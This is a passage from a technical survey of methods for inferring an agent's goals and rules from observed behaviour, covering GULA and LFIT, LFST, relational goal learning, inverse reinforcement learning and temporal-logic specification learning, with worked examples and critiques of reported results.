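GULA's worst-case time is higher than that of listing all possible rules and removing the unwanted ones. In practice GULA is faster, because it discards subsumed rules as it goes. On Boolean network models, many of them from biology, it was about 10 times as fast as the exhaustive method with six variables and 100 times as fast with nine. With a time limit of 1,000 seconds on one processor core, it completed every test with up to 10 variables.

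With 12 variables, GULA sometimes ran out of time when given only some of the transitions. More data can make the task easier, since each extra negative example rules out more candidate rules. In networks with 13 variables, GULA sometimes had to store several thousand rules when given a quarter of the transitions, but rarely more than a few hundred when given them all. Learning from a purposeful agent will usually be harder because the observer sees few states, which leaves many candidate rules.

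PRIDE, an approximate version of GULA described in *Polynomial Algorithm For Learning From Interpretation Transition*, reduces computational complexity from exponential to polynomial. Ribeiro and colleagues describe its output as a subset of the optimal program that is sufficient to explain the observations. The rules are therefore still minimal and consistent with the data, but the set is not complete, so some alternative rules may be missing.

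The missing alternatives could matter for goal inference. In the stopping example, "closed and on" explains both stops, and so do "on and inside" and "closed and outside" together. An algorithm that returns only a sufficient subset could return either explanation, and the observer would not know that the other existed.

### Scoring unseen states

Since GULA's ordinary rules allow anything in an unseen state, Ribeiro and colleagues add a heuristic for making predictions. GULA runs a second time to learn *rules of impossibility*, whose heads never occurred after any observed state that they match. Each rule has a weight, which is the number of observed states it matches. To judge whether a value will occur, the method takes the heaviest matching rule for it, with weight *w*, and the heaviest matching rule against it, with weight *w′*. The score is

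w / (w + w′),

or 0.5 if no rule applies on either side.

For the stopping example, the rules of impossibility are that the agent does not stop when the door is open or when the lamp is off. Each rule matches three of the six observed states. In the unseen state (open, on, in), the only rule in favour of stopping is "on and inside", which matches one observed state, so stopping scores 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The other unseen state, (closed, off, out), gets the same score. The heuristic therefore favours "closed and on" as the condition for stopping, which is correct here.

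The score compares how many states support each of two rules and is not a probability. It depends on which states the agent happened to visit. Preferring widely supported rules is also an assumption, much like preferring simple formulas.

To test the heuristic, Ribeiro and colleagues held back at least a fifth of each network's states and trained GULA on varying shares of the transitions from the rest. They measured accuracy as one minus the average difference between the score and the correct answer, counted as 1 if the value can occur and 0 if it can't. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. On deterministic networks with six variables, accuracy passed 80% once GULA had at least 40% of the training transitions, and with nine variables 5% was enough.

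The results are less impressive for the non-deterministic semantics. Most values can occur under these semantics, so always answering "possible" scores between 60% and 80%. GULA began to beat this baseline when it had more than half of the training transitions. The researchers note that a missing successor acts like noise here because it creates a false negative example. They expect neural networks or random forests to predict more accurately, and see the readable rules as their method's advantage.

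### Unknown values

An observer may also see only part of a state, for example when a camera shows the door but not the lamp. *Learning From Interpretation Transitions with Unknowns* (Ribeiro, Folschette and colleagues, 2024) extends LFIT to such records. Two partial states are *uncertain equal* if no variable has different known values in them. If "?" marks an unknown value, 000 and 0?0 are uncertain equal, but 000 and ?10 are not.

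This affects which states can serve as negative examples. Suppose the observer adds a third episode to the six states, but knows only that the agent stopped with the door closed. The record is (closed, ?, ?), which could be the same state as s2 (closed, off, in), where the agent carried on. A learner that must not rule out a real possibility can no longer use s2 as a negative example for stopping. The minimal rules then become

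- stop ← closed
- stop ← on ∧ inside

The rule "closed" is more general than the real goal, but it applies wherever the real goal does. Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee this kind of *over-approximation*, in which the learned program allows everything that complete data would have allowed, and possibly more. An observer can therefore trust what the program rules out, but can't conclude that the agent would stop whenever a rule applies. Missing values cause similar problems for methods that learn goals directly.

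Records from patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia motivated this work. The dataset has a few hundred samples, about 5,000 variables and up to 70% unknown values per patient. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the analysis of these data to future work and give no accuracy scores. They also plan heuristics that go beyond what the guarantee allows. GULA can handle only a dozen or so variables, and with so many missing values an over-approximation may exclude very little.

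### Neural versions

The symbolic algorithms treat every recorded transition as correct, so a single wrong entry can remove a good rule. Researchers have turned to neural networks partly for this reason. Phua and Inoue (2024) compare several approaches in *Variable Assignment Invariant Neural Networks for Learning Logic Programs*.

NN-LFIT trains a small neural network to imitate one system, then extracts rules from the network's weights. *Learning from Interpretation Transition Using Differentiable Logic Programming Semantics* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents differentiable LFIT, which represents the program as a matrix that mirrors the T_P operator and uses gradient descent to adjust the matrix in small steps that reduce the error. Both methods must be trained again for each new system.

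Phua and Inoue's own methods train one network to take a set of transitions and give each possible rule a probability of belonging to the program. The network is trained on randomly generated deterministic systems and the rules that a symbolic LFIT algorithm finds for them. It can then propose rules for a new system without further optimisation.

δLFIT+ ignores the order of the transitions, but its output still depends on the names of the variables. If two systems differ only because *p* and *q* have swapped names, δLFIT+ has to learn them as separate cases. Its successor, δLFIT2, first renames the variables so that the one whose rules it is learning always comes first. "p ← q" in one system and "q ← p" in the other then both become "v₀ ← v₁". After finding the rule, δLFIT2 restores the original names.

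The table shows the mean squared error between the next states the learned program predicts and the real ones, over all possible states. Zero is a perfect score, and a dash means there is no result.

| Network | Variables | Longest rule | NN-LFIT | δLFIT+ | δLFIT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-node (a) | 3 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.000 |
| Raf | 3 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| 5-node | 5 | 4 | 0.514 | 0.278 | 0.238 |
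| 7-node | 7 | 3 | 0.299 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| Gene network | 12 | 3 | 0.029 | – | 0.005 |
| Budding yeast | 18 | 4 | – | – | 0.121 |

These scores come from a version of δLFIT2 trained on systems with three variables. For a larger system, it examines three variables at a time and skips any group whose values do not determine the next state. It therefore cannot learn a rule with four conditions, which explains its poor result on the 5-node network. Phua and Inoue also tried a four-variable version but could not train it fully; there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible training systems of that size.

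In a second test, they withheld some of the eight transitions of the three-variable networks. For comparison, the "coin toss" column in the next table gives the expected error of a program that reproduces every transition it received and guesses each variable at random in the remaining states. The calculation assumes that the error is an average over all eight states and all variables.

| Transitions given | Coin toss | 3-node (a) | 3-node (b) | Raf |
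|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 0.362 | 0.358 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.183 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.063 |

Given five or more transitions, δLFIT2 had a lower error than NN-LFIT and δLFIT+ on all three networks. But it did no better overall than the coin toss, so the results show little sign that it learned how the systems behave in unseen states. Phua and Inoue give noisy data as a reason for using neural networks, but their 2024 tests leave out some transitions and contain no wrong ones.

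The guarantees of LF1T and GULA do not apply to these networks, which may produce rules that contradict even the transitions they were given. Their output is still a logic program, so an observer can run it on those transitions and find any errors.

### The rules of an automated recruiter

An observer can also apply LFIT to a decision-maker that gives one output for each input, with no sequence of states. *Symbolic AI for XAI* does this for a neural network that evaluates job candidates, treating the applicant's details as the state before a step and the network's output as the state after it. The learned program has a rule to explain each observed case, and the paper calls it a "digital twin" of the network.

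This case is easier than that of a person or robot pursuing a goal, because a fixed network has no memory of earlier applicants and researchers can test it on any combination of details without waiting for rare cases to occur. If its score depended on something missing from the recorded details, two applicants with identical records could receive different scores, and the observer would need GULA's "can" rules.

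Even a perfect twin only models decisions. A rule that gave lower scores to applicants of one sex would show that the scoring was biased, but not whether the designers wanted it to be.

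## Learning goals from successful traces: LFST, 2018 to 2021

GULA and LF1T can both learn the rule "stop ← closed ∧ on", but only as one of several rules about what an agent does. LFST learns only the condition for stopping, and treats it as the agent's goal. It is guaranteed to find a possible goal if one exists, but how useful that guarantee is depends on what "possible goal" means.

### From traces to two sets of states

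As in the door-and-lamp table, Lorthioir and colleagues put the last state of each successful trace into a set of positive examples, S⁺, and every earlier state into a set of negative examples, S⁻. LFST then searches for a consistent DNF. They also assume that time passes in steps and that only the agent's actions change the world.

After the sorting, LFST does not use the actions or the order of the states, as Lorthioir, Inoue and Bourgne (2019) acknowledge in *Inferring Agent's Goals from Observing Successful Traces*. It therefore ignores what the agent could have done instead. However, Lorthioir and colleagues also describe a version that uses these alternatives to add negative examples, under assumptions about how well the agent plans.

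### The search for terms

LFST goes through the positive examples one at a time.

1. Take the next positive example. If a term already in the hypothesis covers it, skip it.
2. Otherwise, list every term that covers it.
3. Pick the most general term on the list, which is the one with the fewest atoms. Among terms of the same length, pick the one that covers the most positive examples.
4. If this term covers a negative example, delete it from the list and go back to step 3.
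5. Otherwise, add the term to the hypothesis and go back to step 1.

The published pseudocode does not fully specify this. It picks terms from a list using an index *i* that it never sets or changes, and the most natural reading is that *i* is the term's length. It also has no rule for breaking ties.

Lorthioir and colleagues adapted LFST from MGI, an incremental concept learner (Henniche, 1994). MGI works from the bottom up, starting with the positive examples and forming terms by least general generalisation, much as SMILE's learner does. Lorthioir and colleagues chose to start from general terms instead, because they expected many negative examples that would show which terms were too general. They expected far fewer positive examples, since a trace has only one last state.

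### The door and the lamp again

The two door-and-lamp episodes give the positive examples s3 (closed, on, in) and s6 (closed, on, out), and the negative examples s1 (open, off, in), s2 (closed, off, in), s4 (open, off, out) and s5 (open, on, out). LFST begins with s3 and tries these terms:

| Term | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no atoms | s3, s6 | s1, s2, s4, s5 | deleted |
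| closed | s3, s6 | s2 | deleted |
| on | s3, s6 | s5 | deleted |
| in | s3 | s1, s2 | deleted |
| closed, on | s3, s6 | none | kept |

"Closed, on" also covers s6, so LFST skips that example and returns "closed, on", the agent's real goal.

LFST prefers terms that cover many positive examples, so it does not choose "on, in", which has the same length and also covers no negative example but covers only s3. Without this preference, LFST could have kept "on, in" for s3 and then "closed, out" for s6, which together form the rival formula that also fits all six labels.

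With the first trace alone, LFST returns "on", because the lamp is off in both negative examples, s1 and s2. With the second trace alone, it returns "closed". Each answer is half of the goal, because a learner that starts from general terms leaves out atoms when it has too little data. A SMILE observer starts from examples, so with only one trace it keeps too many atoms.

Sebag's *A Constraint-Based Induction Algorithm in FOL* describes an older algorithm that helps explain which atoms LFST leaves out. The algorithm works in first-order logic and builds the most general terms that cover a positive example and reject the negative ones, turning each negative example into a constraint on the term. For example, s2 differs from s3 only in the lamp, so a term for s3 must contain "on" to exclude s2. To exclude s5, which has the lamp on, it must also contain "closed" or "in". The other two negative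 examples add no further constraint, because any term with "on" already excludes them. Sebag shows that finding the most general terms requires only the negative examples that give the tightest constraints, called *near misses*, which here are s2 and s5.

Each action in the door-and-lamp world changes one variable, so the state just before success is always a near miss, and whatever the agent changed last must be part of the term. The first trace ends when the agent switches on the lamp, and LFST returns "on". The second ends when the agent closes the door, and LFST returns "closed".

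The observer therefore needs traces that end in different ways. Suppose the agent always starts with the door open and the lamp off, and always closes the door first. Every state with the lamp on is then a success, so LFST will return "on" however many traces it receives.

### An agent with two goals

In one of the SMILE examples, the agent was satisfied with "closed, on" or "open, in". The four episodes there give these examples, leaving out a repeated negative one:

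- positive: (open, on, in), (closed, on, in), (closed, on, out), (open, off, in);
- negative: (open, on, out), (closed, off, in), (closed, off, out).

LFST starts with (open, on, in). Each atom in it also appears in a negative example. Of its pairs, only "open, in" and "on, in" appear in no negative example, and they tie because each covers two positive examples. If LFST picks "open, in", it faces a similar tie at the next example, (closed, on, in), between "closed, on" and "on, in".

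If LFST avoids "on, in" both times, it returns the agent's two goals. If it picks "on, in" either time, it ends with three terms:

"on, in; or closed, on; or open, in".

The extra term covers no state that the other two miss, but LFST never removes it. LFST can therefore list a false goal, as SMILE did.

Each term that LFST keeps is minimal, because dropping any atom would give a shorter term that LFST has already tried and rejected. The terms are therefore among the minimal rules for stopping that GULA would find in the same data. But LFST stops searching once it has covered the positive examples, so its output, unlike GULA's, does not show the observer that other readings exist.

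### What the guarantee says

In 2018, Lorthioir and colleagues stated that the algorithm always provides a possible goal if one exists. They explained that a goal exists when the observations contain "some set of states in which the agent always succeeds and stops". A consistent DNF exists exactly when no state is in both S⁺ and S⁻.

If a state is both a positive and a negative example, no formula can be consistent, because it would have to cover that state and also not cover it. If no state is both, joining the full descriptions of all the positive examples with "or" gives a consistent formula. Each description covers only its own state, so the formula covers every positive example and no negative one.

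LFST always succeeds in the second case because the last term on each positive example's list is the example's full description, which remains even if a negative example eliminates every shorter term. In the first case, the list eventually becomes empty, and the pseudocode has no step for handling that.

The guarantee covers only the recorded states. Like LF1T's rule for stopping, it would hold even for an agent that stops only when its battery runs out, as long as the agent never passed through one of its stopping states on another run. Many goals can also satisfy the guarantee. After the first door-and-lamp trace, five of the eight states have no label, so 2⁵ = 32 of the 256 possible goals are consistent with the trace, and LFST returns an incorrect one.

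Further questions could narrow the choice. Lorthioir and colleagues mention Jackson's Harmonic Sieve, an algorithm that learns a DNF by asking an oracle whether chosen states satisfy it. Two such questions, one about each unseen state, would settle the original door-and-lamp problem. Lorthioir and colleagues ruled the method out because an observer who can only watch has no oracle to ask.

### Where the cost comes from

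A term that covers a given state has only two options for each variable. It can include the value that the variable has in that state, or it can leave the variable out. With *N* variables, this gives

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᴺ

terms, including the one with no atoms. The number of values a variable can take makes no difference.

In the worst case, LFST compares all these terms with every negative example, and does so for every positive example. The time bound is therefore

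O(|S⁺| · |S⁻| · 2ᴺ).

This bound leaves out the work of counting the positive examples each term covers. Including it would replace |S⁻| with |S⁺| + |S⁻|, which at most doubles the bound when most examples are negative.

The bound grows much faster with the number of variables than with the number of examples. Doubling both the positive and negative examples multiplies it by four, as does adding just two variables. A state with 12 variables is covered by 4,096 terms, and a state with 30 by more than a billion.

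### Three test worlds

For their 2021 experiments, Lorthioir and colleagues wrote programs to act as the agent in three small worlds, so they knew the agent's real goals.

In *GridWorld*, the agent moves through a 16 × 16 grid with randomly placed walls, following a path found by a standard route-finding algorithm. Its goal is to reach a dead end, a cell with exactly three walls. The five variables are the agent's position and whether each of the cell's four sides has a wall. The open side of a dead end can be any of the four, so the goal takes four terms of three atoms each. The traces come from eight grids.

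In *CubeWorld*, the agent moves six numbered blocks among three columns. Its goal is to have block 2 at the base of a column, block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 1. The variables are the column and height of each block. Expressing the goal takes three terms, one for each column.

In *421World*, the agent rolls four dice and may keep some and reroll the others. It stops when the dice show at least one 4, one 2 and one 1. The three numbers can fall on the four dice in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so writing the goal takes 24 terms.

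The last column of the table shows how often a program would be right if it always answered "not a goal".

| World | Variables | Real goals | Atoms per goal | Positive examples | Negative examples | Always "not a goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 5 | 4 | 3 | 128 | 1,791 | 93.3% |
| CubeWorld | 12 | 3 | 6 | 100 | 559 | 84.8% |
| 421World | 4 | 24 | 3 | 200 | 882 | 81.5% |

Lorthioir and colleagues compared LFST with MGI and with C4.5, a widely used decision-tree learner. They did not compare it with ordinary goal recognisers, which solve a different problem.

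In each run, the researchers trained all three programs on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. They repeated the experiment with part of the data removed beforehand, in steps of two percentage points up to 90%, and averaged 200 runs for each setting. They describe the missing states as noise, but no state had a wrong label, so the experiment does not show how well LFST works when some labels are wrong.

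### Results

*Accuracy* is the percentage of all test states that a program classifies correctly. *Recall* is the percentage of positive test states that it classifies as goal states.

| World | Data missing | Accuracy: LFST | C4.5 | MGI | Recall: LFST | C4.5 | MGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | none | 99.85 | 99.99 | 98.51 | 100 | 100 | 44.10 |
| GridWorld | 88% | 97.73 | 98.87 | 96.36 | 77.58 | 93.37 | 47.67 |
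| CubeWorld | none | 100 | 98.50 | 89.70 | 100 | 98.51 | 21.99 |
| CubeWorld | 88% | 93.78 | 93.63 | 89.89 | 62.33 | 84.17 | 50.08 |
| 421World | none | 99.51 | 90.90 | 81.58 | 97.67 | 83.43 | 11.31 |
| 421World | 88% | 80.85 | 76.52 | 81.97 | 56.13 | 51.24 | 36.53 |

With all the data, LFST does very well in every world, and its clearest advantage over C4.5 is in 421World. The fuller tables in Lorthioir's doctoral thesis, *Plan and Goal Recognition with Application to Real-Time Strategy Games* (2021), show that LFST keeps this advantage when half the data is missing, with a recall of 90.5% compared with 65.0% for C4.5. A decision tree may be a poor fit for this world because it has to repeat the same tests in many branches to express 24 overlapping goals.

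MGI's accuracy in 421World is 81.58%, almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "not a goal", and it recognises only about one winning roll in nine. Henniche reports in the abstract that MGI learned faster, needed fewer examples and found better definitions than incremental algorithms that start from general terms. Here, however, the algorithm that starts from general terms finds far more of the goal states.

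When 88% of the data is missing, LFST's recall falls below that of C4.5 in GridWorld and CubeWorld. The GridWorld training data then contain only about 11 positive examples and 150 negative ones. In 421World, there are only about 17 positive examples for 24 goals, and both LFST and C4.5 are less accurate than the "not a goal" strategy.

Lorthioir and colleagues explain that, with few negative examples, nothing eliminates terms that are too general. But such terms cover too many states, which would not by itself lower recall. In GridWorld, the position variable may be part of the reason for the lower recall. A single atom can name one cell, and LFST tries single atoms first. If the agent never passed through that cell in the remaining data from the other grids, the term survives. With 150 negative examples and 256 possible positions, at least 106 positions have no negative example. A hypothesis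 made of such terms would recognise the dead ends in the training data and miss others.

Always answering "not a goal" probably scores higher in GridWorld and CubeWorld than the example counts suggest. In GridWorld with all the data, MGI misses 55.9% of the positive test states but misclassifies only 1.49% of all test states. Positive states must therefore make up at most 1.49 / 55.9 = 2.7% of the test set, not the 6.7% implied by the example counts. Always answering "not a goal" would then score at least 97.3%, and MGI would be at most 1.2 percentage points better. The same calculation gives a score of at least 86.8% for CubeWorld. Many traces may have ended in the same dead end, so the researchers may have merged repeated states before testing. LFST's high recall does not depend on this correction.

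### A distance that ignores missed goals

High recall does not show that LFST found the right terms, so Lorthioir and colleagues also measured a *syntactic distance* between the learned formula H and the real goals G. For each term in H, they count the atoms that appear in either that term or a real goal but not in both, and take the smallest count over all the real goals. They then add up the results:

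d(H, G) = Σ over terms h in H of min over goals g in G of |h △ g|,

where h △ g is the set of atoms that belong to exactly one of the two.

Missing and superfluous conditions count equally toward the distance. For the original door-and-lamp goal, "on" has a distance of 1 because "closed" is missing, and "closed, on, in" also has a distance of 1 because "in" is superfluous.

However, the sum includes only the terms that the learner found, so a goal it missed adds nothing to the distance. For the agent whose goal is "closed, on" or "open, in", the formula "closed, on" has a distance of 0, although half of the answer is missing. An empty formula also has a distance of 0, but "on, in; or closed, on; or open, in" has a distance of 2, even though it covers exactly the right states.

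This makes the reported distances hard to interpret. In GridWorld, MGI's average distance stays at about 4, and LFST's is lower until 60% of the data is missing. LFST's distance then rises to just under 9 in the worst case. The four real goals have 12 atoms in total, but this distance does not support Lorthioir and colleagues' conclusion that LFST still finds almost a third of the atoms in each goal. A term that names only a position has one wrong atom and lacks three right ones, so it is 4 away from every real goal. Two such terms give a distance of 8 without containing any correct atom.

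Similarly, they say the distance in CubeWorld cannot exceed 18, the total number of atoms in the three goals. But three terms with one wrong atom each would have a distance of 21, and more terms could raise it further. In 421World, by contrast, they describe the distance as relatively low for both LFST and MGI, even though MGI recognises only 11% of the winning rolls.

A fairer measure would also compare each real goal with the nearest learned term, so that missed goals count. It could also cover C4.5. Lorthioir and colleagues leave C4.5 out because it returns a classification instead of a formula, but each branch of a decision tree that ends in "positive" is a conjunction of tests, so these branches together form a DNF.

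### Running time

The timings agree with the complexity analysis. LFST and MGI take about the same time in GridWorld, which has five variables. In CubeWorld, which has 12, MGI is about seven times faster than LFST because it uses a heuristic to search for terms. C4.5 is slower than both, taking between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds to build a tree in these two worlds. The researchers ran the programs in Python on an old two-core processor, so the ranking may partly reflect the implementations.

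They regard running time as LFST's main weakness in the experiments. In the thesis, Lorthioir suggests grouping similar positive examples and counting the atoms that all members of a group share. LFST could then start with terms of about that length instead of the shortest ones. For s3 and s6 the shared atoms are "closed" and "on", so the search would start at length two and find the goal almost at once. With only the first trace, the group would contain only s3, and all three of its atoms would count as shared. A search starting at length three would return "closed, on, in" instead of "on", so the shortcut could also change which mistake LFST makes.

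### Attempts to use the learned goals

The other half of Lorthioir's thesis is about recognising a player's plan in *StarCraft*, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. The recognition method needs a list of possible goals. LFST is meant to provide such a list, but Lorthioir took the goals from expert knowledge because it was available and more accurate.

He proposes combining the two methods. An observer could stop recordings of many games after 12 minutes, treating the final state of each as a positive example and all earlier states as negative ones. LFST would then produce a list of goals for the plan recogniser. Lorthioir notes that some recordings would be misleading, for instance when a player has just lost buildings in an attack. A more basic difficulty is that each recording stops at a fixed time, so its last state need not be one the player was aiming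 for.

His alternative is to stop each recording just before the player's first attack. Players tend to finish a build order, a planned series of buildings and units, before they attack, so this moment is better evidence of a completed goal. But StarCraft has many types of unit and building, and a description with a variable for each would soon make LFST's search impractical.

Lorthioir and colleagues also planned to supply LFST with an action model from LFIT or SMILE. They tried both on their data and reported promising results, but gave no figures. They had not yet connected either one to LFST. They found SMILE more robust than LFIT to missing data but less effective in some cases.

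Lorthioir has since moved to robotics. According to AIST, a Japanese research institute, he began working in 2022 on plan recognition for remotely operated robots, which aims to anticipate the operator's movements and help carry them out. A 2025 paper on this work uses landmarks, which are facts that must hold or actions that must occur on the way to a goal. In the landmark method that his thesis reviews, the recogniser ranks candidate goals by how many of their landmarks the agent has already achieved.

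Other researchers have tried to learn goal conditions without a clear signal of success. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* uses recordings that are not divided into stages and short descriptions such as "collect wood, then craft boat, then go across river". For each subgoal, it learns a classifier that tests whether a state satisfies it. The descriptions supply some of the information that LFST gets from the moment the agent stops.

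### Goals the agent never reaches

LFST can learn only from observed successes. If one of an agent's goals is hard to reach and the agent always chooses an easier one, no trace will end at the harder goal, and LFST will have no basis for adding a term for it. Lorthioir and colleagues give the example of a GridWorld agent that reaches only three of the four kinds of dead end during the recordings. The hypothesis may then contain three correct terms and lack the fourth.

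A person reading those three terms would probably guess the rule. Lorthioir and colleagues suggest forming the broader concept "dead end", a cell with three walls whichever way it faces, and keeping it if no negative example contradicts it. This would fill the gap, but LFST cannot form the concept itself, so a person or another program would have to supply it.

The underlying difficulty is that each atom in a formula gives the value of one particular variable, so LFST cannot express "three walls" or "some die shows a 4" directly. It has to learn the same idea separately for every direction, column or die, which is why a dice game that takes one sentence to explain needs 24 terms.

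## Goals with variables and goals about the course of events, 2015 to 2026

LFST's terms only list values of particular variables in the agent's last state, so it cannot express a goal that is a general pattern, such as "three walls", or one that depends on the order of events. Researchers have developed learners for both kinds of goal, using languages with logical variables or with operators for time. More formulas in these richer languages fit the same recordings, so an observer needs more data or stronger assumptions to choose one.

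### One rule instead of many terms

A single rule with variables can replace the four terms that LFST needs for a dead end in GridWorld:

`achieved(S) :- count(D, wall(S, D), 3).`

Here S is a state and D is a side of the agent's cell. The condition holds when exactly three sides have a wall, whichever three they are.

The rule also covers kinds of dead end that the agent never reached during the recordings, which LFST's terms would leave out. Covering them may be a mistake, since the agent could have a reason to avoid them. A single episode in which the agent starts in such a dead end and walks out would refute the rule, because that state would be a negative example.

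The saving is larger in the dice game, where LFST needs 24 terms. One rule replaces them:

`achieved(S) :- shows(S, A, 4), shows(S, B, 2), shows(S, C, 1).`

The variables A, B and C stand for dice. A die cannot show two numbers at once, so the three conditions always pick out different dice.

A learner can find these rules only if its background knowledge represents the sides or the dice as objects of the same kind. For the first rule, it must also be able to count. Könik and Laird's rule for choosing a door likewise worked on any map because someone had supplied the relations between rooms, doors and paths.

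### Learning what counts as winning

In the general game playing competition, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019), in *Inductive general game playing*, reverse the task, so that the learner receives records of play and has to work out the rules. They took 50 games from the competition, including Sudoku and Checkers, and set four tasks for each:

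- *legal*: which moves a player may make in a given state;
- *next*: which facts will hold in the next state, given the current state and the players' moves;
- *goal*: what reward each player has in a given state;
- *terminal*: whether the game is over.

The rules for *next* are an action model, and the rules for *goal* define success using variables. None of the tasks is to learn a decision model.

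In Fizz Buzz, a player counts upwards but says "fizz" for multiples of three, "buzz" for multiples of five and "fizzbuzz" for multiples of both. In one recorded state, the count is 31 and the player has given 20 correct answers. The positive example is that the player's reward is 50, and the negative examples are that it is 0, 25, 75 or 100. The reference solution has five rules, one of which is

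`goal(player, 50) :- true_success(S), less_than(S, 25), less_than(19, S).`

This means that 20 to 24 correct answers earn a reward of 50.

A program produced the records by playing each game 1,000 times, for up to 100 steps, and choosing every move at random. The researchers then gave four ILP systems 30 minutes to learn each relation. In the table, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. The other columns give the percentage of games in which a method made no mistakes on the test data. The "majority answer" method ignores the current state and predicts that a fact holds if it held at least half the time in training.

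| Method | Goal: balanced accuracy | Goal: perfect | Legal: perfect | Next: perfect | Terminal: perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 82 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 92 | 34 | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| Aleph | 83 | 32 | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| ASPAL | 52 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Metagol | 74 | 48 | 28 | 6 | 52 |
| ILASP* | 92 | 46 | 44 | 18 | 52 |

The goal relation looks much easier than the next state partly because the majority answer alone is perfect for it in 16 of the 50 games (32%). The majority answer ignores the state, so it can only be perfect if the correct answers never change from one test state to another. The test data for those 16 games therefore could not show whether a learner had found what the reward depends on. Metagol, the best system on this relation, was perfect in 24 games, only eight more than the majority answer.

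The harder goals need long definitions. For Connect Four, the reference solution has 14 rules with 72 literals (atoms or negated atoms). It first defines rows, columns and diagonals, then uses them to define a line. Without these concepts, the definition would need more than 400 literals. The learner is not given the concepts and would have to invent them, which is difficult for ILP systems. Cropper and colleagues report that the systems usually ran out of time rather than returning a wrong answer, and that Metagol has difficulty learning programs of more than eight rules.

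These experiments test whether a learner can find a relational goal when the records include the reward, but not whether it can infer a goal from behaviour, because players who move at random reveal nothing about what they want. Even with real players, the reward set by the rules may differ from a player's own goal, as when a parent tries to let a child win.

### Rewards with variables

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from the demonstrator's choice of actions. A reward function gives a number for each action in each state, and the method looks for one under which the demonstrator's actions are the best available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) presents the first such method for rewards with variables, which has three steps.

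1. From the demonstrations, learn a score q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, so that the demonstrator's action usually has the highest score.
2. Adjust the scores by adding the same number to every action in a state. This doesn't change which action is best, but it does change the rewards calculated in the next step. The method looks for adjustments that leave few different reward values.
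3. Calculate the reward for each recorded step and fit a relational decision tree to the results.

For a step from *s* to *s′*, the calculation in step 3 is

r = q(s, a) − γ · max q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over all actions *b* available in *s′*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The method treats the score as the total reward from that step onwards, so subtracting the part still to come leaves the reward for the step itself. Suppose γ is 0.9, waiting in the goal state scores 10, and the move that leads there scores 9. The reward for waiting is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the reward for the move is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

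The highest-scoring action in each state is always optimal for the rewards calculated this way, so the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal for those rewards if it rarely differs from the highest-scoring action. The decision tree in step 3 may add further error. It is built with Tilde, the ILP system that the Leuven group used to analyse its football players.

Munzer and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with blocks. The demonstrator put all the blocks in a single stack in one task and on the floor in the other. Each demonstration ended when the demonstrator first chose to wait, much like the special stopping action in LFST. But this learner also received single steps from random states, which showed the results of other actions. It performed well with 15 demonstrations and 300 random steps.

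For the task of putting everything on the floor, the learner usually found one of two rewards. One was high when a certain number of blocks, such as four, had nothing on top of them. The other was high when no block was on another. With four blocks, both rewards are high in the same states and lead to the same demonstrations. With six blocks, the first reward is high when there are four stacks, so two blocks may still be off the floor. Munzer and colleagues note that nothing in the demonstrations favours either reward, so the choice depends on assumptions hidden in the learner.

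Training on a mixture of four-block and five-block demonstrations solved this problem, and the learned reward then worked with six blocks. The mixture rules out that reward because four clear blocks are not enough in a five-block world. Watching the agent in a different-sized world may therefore be more useful to an observer than watching it repeat the task in the same one.

Learning the reward did not work better than learning the policy directly when only the number of blocks changed. Relational rules transfer well between worlds of different sizes, whether they describe rewards or actions. The case for learning a reward is stronger when the effects of actions change, as with the broken switch that made the cloned decision rules fail.

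### When the order matters

Suppose a door opens from the inside without a key, but the agent wants to be holding the key before it opens the door, so that it cannot lock itself out. An observer records four episodes and knows which ones satisfied the agent. The table lists the atoms true at each moment.

| Episode | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
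| 1 | none | key | key, open | – | yes |
| 2 | none | open | key, open | – | no |
| 3 | none | none | key | key, open | yes |
| 4 | none | none | open | key, open | no |

All four episodes end in the same state, so that state is both a positive and a negative example. No condition on the final state can be consistent with these labels.

The observer could add a variable for whether the agent ever opened the door without the key. That would be enough, but only an observer who already suspected that this order mattered would think to add it. Otherwise the state would have to include the whole history. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) points out that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. This problem, known as the curse of history, makes the approach impractical when different candidate goals depend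 on different past events.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can describe the order directly. It adds four main operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X φ: φ holds at the next moment;
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later moment;
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later moment;
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment until then.

The agent's requirement is "¬open U key", which means the door stays closed until the agent has the key. Episode 1 satisfies the formula because the agent has the key at the second moment and the door was closed before that. Episode 2 violates it because the door is open at the second moment, when the agent still has no key.

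### Searching for the smallest formula

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) shows how to find a smallest LTL formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. A formula's size is the number of different subformulas it contains. "¬open U key" has four: "open", "¬open", "key" and the whole formula.

Their algorithm turns the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a propositional logic formula true.

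1. Start with size *n* = 1.
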